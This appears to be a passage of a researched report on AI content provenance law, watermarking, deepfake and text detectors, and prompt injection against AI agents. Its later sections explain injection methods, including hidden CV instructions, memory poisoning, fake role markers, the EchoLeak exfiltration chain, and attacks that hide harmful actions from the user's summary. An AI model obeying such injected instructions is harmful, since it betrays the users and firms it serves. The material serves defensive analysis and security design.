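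Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out the European transparency duties. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the law firm COBALT notes that these duties kept their August date. The only exception was for older systems, which had four more months, until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

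The Act requires marks to be machine-readable and "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible". The feasibility condition probably means that a provider does not break the law merely because a paraphrase can remove its mark.

The European Commission published a more detailed code of practice on 10 June 2026 and later, with the EU's AI Board, confirmed that it was adequate, according to Reed Smith and Faegre Drinker. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds companies either way. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at about 190, and Information Age names Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among them. The rules make an exception for very short text. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussions with major providers. That threshold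 is sensible because a text with 65% green tokens needs about 180 tokens in total to reach a z of 4.

Anthropic applies its watermarks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to Europe. By December it listed text watermarks for both its older and newer models. Some of the older models may not watermark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, the duty on professional users covers AI-generated text only if someone publishes it to inform the public about certain topics of public interest. Even then, the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A company can therefore send the clerk an AI-written letter without saying that AI wrote it.

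California's SB 942, as enacted in 2024, applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and does not cover text. Generated content must carry a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Providers must also let users add a visible label. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploads starting on 1 January 2027.

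China's rules already require platforms to check the metadata of uploaded files for a hidden label. The platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if it finds the label, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and suspected to be AI-generated if the platform finds other signs of generation. The rules encourage watermarks but require only the metadata label, which is much easier to remove. Providers may supply a copy without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling the copy, but they must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

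## Detecting synthetic content that carries no mark

A fraudster who runs an open model on his own computer can make a picture with no signed record or watermark. A detector looks for the only evidence left, which is in the picture itself, and does not require the cooperation of whoever made it.

### What a detector learns

To build a detector, developers train a neural network on labeled examples of genuine and generated content, so that it gives the generated examples higher scores. They do not specify which features it should use.

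One useful trace comes from upsampling, the step in which many image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture. This step fills in neighbouring pixels from the same few numbers, which can leave regular patterns that a camera does not produce. Other methods leave other traces. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) separates images from older generative adversarial networks, images from newer diffusion models, and real pictures with a swapped face. A detector that has learned the traces of one kind may miss the others.

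A network can also learn a shortcut. If the developers compressed their genuine pictures but not their fakes, the network can score well by recognising compression, and will then miss any compressed fake.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

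### Tests on newer and circulating media

Most older test collections contain fakes that researchers made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead contains material that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024, on social media or through a free checking service. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The team labelled each item by tracing originals, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of manipulation.

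Two tests from 2026 used newer video generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used nine generators to continue scenes from the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, producing 16,056 fakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) compared 271 real clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 imitations from seven generators.

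| Test | Detectors | AUC on older collections | AUC on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, video | 3 | 87–96% | 50–63% |
| Chandra and colleagues, audio | 3 | 99–100% | 43–58% |
| Chandra and colleagues, images | 3 | 94–99% | 52–56% |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis videos | 7 | 67.6–98.6% | 43.9–57.3% (averages) |
| Shykula and colleagues, public speaking | 9 | 75.6–94.3% | 44.0–69.7% |

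Most of these detectors did little better than guessing on the new material. They were all research models that the testers used without retraining.

Commercial detectors did better. The best ones that Chandra and colleagues tested correctly classified about 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio result is biased in their favour, because when the team could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The lead on images has also shrunk. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports 81% for a simple open detector that had originally scored 63%, only two points above what calling every image fake would have scored.

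The same problem affects *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a test on political fakes. It used 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, and more than 80% of each were fake. Four of nine commercial tools were more accurate on images than a rule that called everything fake, but none of the three tested on video were. The best commercial tools had an AUC, which does not depend on the share of fakes, of 96% on images but only 78% on video. GPT-5 reached 97% on images and 85% on video. Some of its success may have come from finding published fact-checks, because the paid chatbots could search the web.

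A high AUC does not guarantee good decisions. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images and found that several were good at ranking fakes above genuine pictures but had badly chosen default thresholds. Ordinary users see only the verdict at the default threshold.

Newer training data can restore much of the lost performance. Shykula and colleagues' nine detectors were all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The researchers retrained the best one on clips from an open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%, although the new training data included no Veo clips. Its AUC on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70%. Training on a different open generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average AUC across all generators from 76% to 72%. Developers therefore need recent examples, but cannot assume that clips from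 every new generator will improve detection.

### Compression, filters and re-recording

Many of the traces are faint differences between pixels or sounds, and ordinary handling can erase them. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a collection of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images that researchers sent through services such as WhatsApp and Instagram two to six times. They also converted the images to physical form and back, for example by photographing a screen that displayed them. The detector in *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) caught 76.7% of the collection's original fakes but only 45.4% after such a conversion.

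Liang and colleagues simulated how a video spreads on social media. Five versions of detectors built on multimodal language models caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before the simulation and 1.4% after it.

Audio detectors have the same weakness. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, played fake speech aloud and re-recorded it with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. Retraining it with simulated room acoustics brought the rate down only to 11.0%.

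People on social platforms also commonly add subtitles, stickers, scrolling comments and beauty filters to their videos. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines these additions and reports that detectors' accuracy fell from 99% on FaceForensics++ to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. In Chandra and colleagues' audio, background music, which a fraudster can add without knowing anything about detectors, raised the share of fakes that detectors missed by 26 percentage points.

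Lin and colleagues found that further compression or blurring made little difference to most detectors. Their material came from social media, so platforms had probably already destroyed the traces that compression would remove.

### How well people detect fakes

According to Shykula and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 56 studies found that human accuracy at detecting fakes was near chance. That average covers fakes of very different quality. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which accuracy ranged from 71% for poorer deepfakes to 24% for the best.

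Shykula and colleagues ran their own test, mostly on technical students, who judged silent five-second clips in 232 sessions. Participants recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. They called only 24.0% of the real clips fake. Someone guessing would flag real and fake clips equally often, so the researchers are too pessimistic when they call 52.6% barely above chance.

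For one generator, LTX 2.3, the students did no better than guessing. When it started from a real first frame, they flagged 25.2% of its clips, about the same share as for real footage. Three of the detectors had AUCs of 80–84% on these clips, so software can sometimes use traces that people cannot see.

Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fake crisis videos made with open generators and 52.9% of those made with closed ones. On average, the seven conventional detectors did no better than chance on 633 fakes that all five reviewers took for real (AUC 47.5%, where chance is 50%).

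Training can help people detect fake images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. For speech, combining opinions worked much better than training. In *Warning*, hearing examples of fakes beforehand raised listeners' AUC only from 74% to 76%, but averaging many listeners' answers for each clip raised it to about 95%. A newsroom could use a panel to check a recording, but this wouldn't help a clerk who has to judge a phone call alone.

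### Text detectors and non-native writers

Language models tend to choose likely words, so many text detectors use a model of their own to calculate how likely each word was, and treat very predictable text as generated. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which can make their text predictable too.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English examination, but almost none by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detectors flagged far fewer of those essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary.

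According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied that its detector's false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. This claim covers only the company's own product, so a university cannot use it to judge other detectors.

Detection products vary widely. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on 135,389 mostly academic documents by non-native writers, each in its original form and after a professional editor had revised it. Documents from 2018 to 2022 predate the widespread use of ChatGPT, so the study counted every flag on them as a false positive.

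| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

After editors changed the manuscripts' style, some detectors flagged more of them as AI-generated and others flagged fewer, so style affects the verdict even when a person wrote every word. Binoculars' false positive rate of 0.0% is good for honest writers, but it does not measure how many AI texts the detector catches. The archive has no manuscripts by native speakers, so the rates show how often the detectors misclassify non-native writers' work but not whether they misclassify it more often than native speakers' work.

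Dishonest writers can often avoid detection. In older experiments, asking ChatGPT to rewrite its college admission essays in literary language cut detection rates from as high as 100% to 13% or less. A university that punishes students based only on a detector's result may therefore punish honest students and miss those who made a small effort to disguise generated text.

### What an alarm is worth

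As with the firm's 10,000 photographs, most alarms are false when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks a million items, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine items:

- Fakes flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- Genuine items flagged: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980
- Total alarms: 950 + 19,980 = 20,930
- Share of alarms that are right: 950 / 20,930 ≈ 4.5%

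About 21 of every 22 items the detector flags are genuine. The platform can use the flags to decide what to examine more closely, but deleting every flagged item would do great harm. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 69% of the items that both flagged would be synthetic. Detectors with similar training data are likely to share mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

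Suppose a court uses the same detector on 1,000 disputed recordings, half of them fake. It flags 475 of the 500 fakes and 10 of the 500 genuine recordings, so 475 of its 485 flags, or about 98%, are correct.

The detector has the same error rates in both cases. An alarm multiplies the odds that an item is fake by 47.5, which is the detection rate of 0.95 divided by the false-alarm rate of 0.02. Odds of 1 to 999 on the platform become about 1 to 21, and even odds in court become 47.5 to 1.

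The 98% figure holds only if the detector performs as well on the exhibits as it did in testing. If re-recording lowered its catch rate to 60% and raised its false positive rate to 20%, only 75% of its alarms would be correct. The court also has to justify the assumption that half the recordings are fake. A defendant has a reason to dispute a damaging recording whether or not it is genuine, so the challenge is weak evidence of forgery.

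### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gets from dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named it in 2019. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to the International Criminal Court, where a commander filmed giving an unlawful order might claim that someone cloned his voice. He can benefit even if the judges don't believe him, because the claim may delay the trial and force an expensive dispute between experts.

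In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such claims persuade the public. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read a made-up response. In some versions the politician suggested that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in others he blamed his opponents for spreading a fake.

Among people who read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim (blaming opponents and appealing to general uncertainty) raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, and at least as much as a simple denial. The claims mostly failed among the about 3,500 participants who saw the scandal on video. Blaming opponents raised support in one of the two video experiments, and appealing to general uncertainty did so in neither. The claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal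 and generally left trust in the media unchanged.

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find an effect for video. In an online experiment in Germany, 182 people watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after an apology. They were also more inclined to think the clip was fake.

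The results conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues compared the claims about video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the damage done by admitting fault. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the clip was fake explained only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings. Familiarity may also matter, since participants were somewhat familiar with half of the videos in the American experiments.

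The evidence for a liar's dividend is strong for written reports but unsettled for video. Both studies predate the generators in *DF26*. Schiff and colleagues first submitted their paper in April 2022, and Grohmann and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2024. Now that viewers miss nearly half of new fakes, a politician's claim that a genuine video is fake may be easier to believe, but neither study could test that.

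### Signed records, watermarks and detectors compared

| Method | What a positive result proves | When it fails | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Who signed the file, and that nobody has changed the protected parts since | A platform removes the record, a thief steals the key, or someone photographs a screen | The maker of the camera or software, and every platform that passes the file on |
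| Watermark | That a particular company's model probably generated or processed the content | Someone paraphrases or forges it, the text is too short, or the model never adds one | The company that runs the model, which must also let others use its detector |
| Detector | Only that the content resembles known fakes | The generator is new, someone has compressed or re-recorded the content, or fakes are so rare that most alarms are false | Nobody who made or shared the content |

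## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a model reads

The email that made the firm's AI assistant change a supplier's bank details was a prompt injection. Signed records, watermarks and detectors would not have stopped it, because a real supplier could have written and signed the email.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund policy. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions somewhere the application will read them while working for someone else. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) gives documents, tool results, support tickets and web pages as examples of such places.

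Indirect injection is harder for a firm to control than direct injection. The firm can ban a customer who attacks its chatbot, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send instructions to an assistant that reads the inbox. The victim is the person using the assistant, who may never see the text that caused the damage.

Several other attacks on models look similar:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Result |
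|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | His own messages to an application | The model follows him instead of the developer |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the model reads while working for someone else | The model follows him instead of its user or developer |
| Jailbreaking | His own messages to a model | The model breaks its maker's rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon |
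| Training-data poisoning | Examples that a model learns from | The model itself changes, for everyone who uses it |
| Adversarial image | Small details of a picture | The model misidentifies what the picture shows |

Jailbreaking and direct injection can use the same tricks, but a jailbreaker wants output that the model's maker prohibits, so arguments about jailbreaks are about how harmful the output is. After a researcher shared what were supposed to be dangerous answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. An injected model's output can look entirely harmless, such as a bank account number in a payment record, which is a problem only if an attacker chose it.

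A picture can also carry a prompt injection, if it contains readable text that the model then follows.

### A CV, a stored note and a polite web page

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, technical director David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This is an indirect injection because the applicant never uses the recruiter's system. It would still be one if the line were visible, although the recruiter might then notice it. If the hidden line instead falsely claimed a degree, it would be an ordinary lie. A model that accepted it would make the same mistake as a trusting recruiter, and teaching the model to ignore instructions in CVs would not prevent this.

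Some agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences. Suppose an email gets the clerk's assistant to save a note that all invoices should be copied to an outside address. The assistant will read the note in later sessions, even if the clerk has deleted the email. This delayed form of indirect injection is called memory poisoning. Like training-data poisoning, it has a lasting effect, but it doesn't change the model, and deleting the note solves the problem once someone finds it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, using poisoned memory among other methods. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that attackers have also planted configuration files that agents load and trust in every session.

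The hardest case is a website whose owner asks AI agents to wait ten seconds between requests. The text comes from an outsider, addresses the model and may change what the agent does, so a definition based only on those features would count it as an injection. But the owner is entitled to say how others may use the site and is not trying to take control away from the agent's user. Website owners have long made similar requests to automated programs in a file called robots.txt, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company's web crawler follows them. If the same page told the agent to submit its user's home address, that would be an injection, because the owner has no authority over the user's data. An injection therefore cannot be identified from its wording alone, which is one reason filters have trouble detecting injections.

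Defenders can also use prompt injection against attackers' AI agents. SecurityWeek mentions tests in which deceptive prompts lured these agents into decoys and dead ends and cut the success of attacks by up to 91%.

### One sequence of tokens

When the clerk asks her assistant to summarise the morning's email, the application works roughly like this:

1. It takes the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to help the firm's staff with their correspondence.
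2. It adds the clerk's request.
3. It fetches the emails and adds their text.
4. It passes all of this to the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins.
5. The model calculates each token of its reply from the whole sequence. Some of these tokens are commands, such as "open this record", which the application carries out.

The markers are tokens as well. Developers train the model to give more weight to text that follows the developer's marker than to text in a fetched email. That priority is a learned tendency, like writing grammatical sentences. Every word of the email is still part of the model's input, and no fixed rule stops the email from changing the output.

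Attackers imitate the format of more trusted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected successful attacks from a public competition and reran 2,679 of them on 15 models. Attacks with imitation markers, or with fake messages from the user and the assistant, were among the most effective and worked about 30% of the time. An application can remove genuine markers from an email, but it cannot easily remove all the text that resembles them.

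### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after older attacks such as SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a customer types in the "name" box, and if the customer types SQL, the database may run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

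David C argues that nobody should expect a similar remedy for prompt injection. His argument has four premises:

1. SQL injection happens when a database runs someone's data as a command.
2. Databases process commands and data differently, so developers can enforce the separation.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only ever predicts the next token.
4. The available defences, such as detecting attacks, training models to favour real instructions and marking outside text as data, try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

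He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and that organisations should instead reduce its likelihood and impact. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The first two premises are uncontroversial. The third is true of current models, but a future design might process instructions and data separately. The third premise therefore gives more support to the conclusion that a complete fix "may never" come than to the post's stronger claim that the risk "can't be mitigated".

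One reply to the fourth premise is that better training has greatly reduced how often attacks succeed. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, gives single-attempt success rates for attacks on models that operate a computer through its screen: 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. Cheaper models have improved too, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times.

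These gains show that training is worthwhile, which David C does not deny. But unlike a parameterised query, training still leaves a 0.43% failure rate, and an attacker can search for the inputs that get through.

The other reply is that the software around a model can enforce a separation that the model cannot, for instance by withholding sensitive tools once the model has read an outsider's text. This reply is stronger, but David C recommends the same thing, citing 2025 work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. He regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it, so the sensible response is to limit that authority. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a fix. A system can guarantee that an email never triggers a payment, but an assistant whose job is to pay the invoices it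 receives has to let outsiders' text influence payments.

David C's comparison with SQL injection is harder to dismiss. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and safer defaults became established only after a decade of breaches. Firms are now adding language models to their applications in much the same way.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their firm's emails and documents. The security researchers at Aim Labs found it, and Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider could use it to extract a firm's internal information by sending one email. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, notes that it required no action by the user. The attack depended on a series of components that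 each trusted something they should not have:

| Component | What it accepted |
|---|---|
| Injection detector | An email whose instructions seemed to address a human reader |
| Document search | The outsider's email as a relevant source, placed beside confidential files when the employee later asked a work question |
| Language model | The email's text as instructions to put confidential information into a web address |
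| Link filter | A form of outside link that it did not recognise |
| Browser | An automatic request to an approved Microsoft service, which passed the address on to the attacker's server |

An ordinary question to Copilot was enough to make it read the email and the confidential files together. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Only the third failure is specific to language models. The last two are familiar web security problems, and fixing either would have kept the information inside the firm even if the attacker fully controlled the model. The second is a design choice, since Copilot could have kept outsiders' emails apart from confidential documents, although it would then have been less useful for questions that involve both. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

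### What the benchmarks measure

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early standard test. It gives an agent simulated tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and sets it 97 ordinary tasks. In 629 security tests, the data the agent reads also contains an attacker's instruction. Attacks on the best agents of the time succeeded in less than 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%.

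Fixed tests become outdated quickly because developers can train their models against known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In one, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and keep it out of the assistant's final answer, because many users read only that answer.

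Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's developer and training seemed to matter more.

The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. This supports David C's view that the weakness lies in how language models work in general.

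Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess both. But the rates are also lowered by including beginners' attempts and early drafts, and by leaving out most attacks that caused the harmful action but failed to conceal it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its official rate. An expert who had the same information and did not care about concealment could therefore succeed more often than the published rates suggest.

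### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against someone who studies it and changes the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 includes both kinds of test. In the fixed test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from its competitions. The chance that an attacker succeeded at least once was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

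Fable 5.1 did much worse against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practising on the test scenarios. The card reports results for two versions of Shade on coding tasks and one on computer use. It also reports a separate browser test that used attacks developed against an older Claude model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
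|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are separate checks that inspect what the model's tools return before the model acts on it. In the browser test, another check could also block dangerous actions.

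The coding results mostly reflect the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's safety system passes it requests that look like hacking. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but users are still exposed when the safety system sends their requests to Opus 4.8. The results also don't allow a fair comparison of the two models, since the requests that looked most like hacking went to Opus 4.8.

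Anthropic considers the test very permissive towards attackers, because real attackers cannot practise on the exact tasks they will face. But the test is also lenient on Fable 5.1, because Gray Swan trained the first attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged, so the attacker could not adapt to the new model. The 0% result in the browser test has the same limitation, because those attacks also predate Fable 5.1.

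OpenAI's figures show a similar weakness to injections in outside text. According to Cross, the company reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed about one in 10,000 direct tests and one in 35 indirect tests. The two companies used different attacks, so these rates do not show whose model is safer.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, in simulated office work such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its claim is consistent with the other results.

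### Why repetition matters

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, as with repeated calls to the bank's voice check. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success.

An attacker can make those hundred attempts by rewording an email or sending it again. Models choose their words partly at random, and Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked once often failed when they repeated them on the same model. An attack that fails at first might also work on a later attempt. The attacker can also spread his attempts across many victims. If an email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking any one assistant, sending it to 1,000 of them will hijack one on average.

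Real attempts are not fully independent. In another Gray Swan test, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in those but keep failing in the rest.

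The formula therefore overstates the danger in a well-defended scenario, but the single-attempt rate understates it almost everywhere. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 operating a computer rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. Counting only successful attempts can also make safeguards look better than they are, because an attacker may need to succeed just once. Against the stronger coding attacker, safeguards cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters but protected only two more of the 40 scenarios.

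A firm can limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging what the model reads and does and investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. Such monitoring helps against someone who tests emails on the firm's own assistant, but an attacker can also practise on another copy of the same product.

### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

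Most of the best-documented cases are demonstrations. Researchers found EchoLeak and reported it privately. In April 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a tool presented as supplying a random fact each day could later change its own description and make an assistant send the user's WhatsApp history to a stranger. The four July 2026 attacks that Constantin describes also came from research teams. These demonstrations prove that an attack is possible on a real product, but not how often criminals use it.

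Criminals appear to have started using indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they are developing tools to target AI agents. According to figures cited by SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed.

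Check Point's figure counts detections rather than successful attacks, and some detections may be researchers' tests or harmless text. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag 1% of prompts even if nobody were attacking. But false positives would not explain a fivefold rise if the detector and its false positive rate stayed the same, so attempts have probably increased. How many succeed is unknown, partly because a well-concealed attack leaves the user with an ordinary-looking answer and no reason to report anything.

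## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and on whose authority

The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the firm allows the model to do. A hijacked assistant that has permission to send mail, for example, can forward confidential contracts. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the column *AI & LAW*, advises firms to separate permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send.

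A firm can limit this authority even when it can't improve the model. Suppose attackers send the assistant 1,000 injected emails a year and one succeeds. If the assistant can make a single payment of up to £40,000 before anyone notices, the expected loss is up to £40,000 a year. Limiting the payment to £500 cuts the expected loss to up to £500 a year, even if the same number of attacks succeed.

### The confused deputy

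The assistant that changed the bank details was a confused deputy, because it used its own authority over the payment records on behalf of a sender who had none. The payment system confirmed that the assistant had permission to make the change and made it.

The programmer Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to the system folder where it kept its usage statistics, and that folder also held the computer's billing file. Users could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

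Hardy's remedy required users to give the compiler the right to write to a file along with the file's name, so that it would act on a user's request with that user's authority. In the clerk's case, the assistant would act on the email with the sender's authority, which doesn't extend to the payment records. This is hard to do because a language model reads the clerk's request and the email as one sequence, and the software around it can't easily determine which of them led to an action.

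### Three questions behind one login

When the director logs in to the payment system and presses "pay", those actions establish at once several things that the system has to check separately when an agent makes the payment.

| Question | The director acts himself | The assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is acting? | The director, who has logged in | The assistant, if it has an identity of its own |
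| For whom? | Himself | The director or the clerk, if the record names them |
| Did that person approve this action? | Yes, he pressed the button | Perhaps, but he may only have asked for a summary |

Many firms skip these questions by giving the agent a person's own login. If the agent uses the director's login and a supplier's bank details change overnight, the log will show that the director changed them. He may have done it himself, or the agent may have done it at his request or at an attacker's. The entry would look the same in each case, so the firm couldn't trace the mistake or hold anyone to account. It also couldn't cut off the agent without locking out the director.

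NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, calls this kind of sharing common. It warns that the same problem arises when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account, where it can do anything the employee can. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

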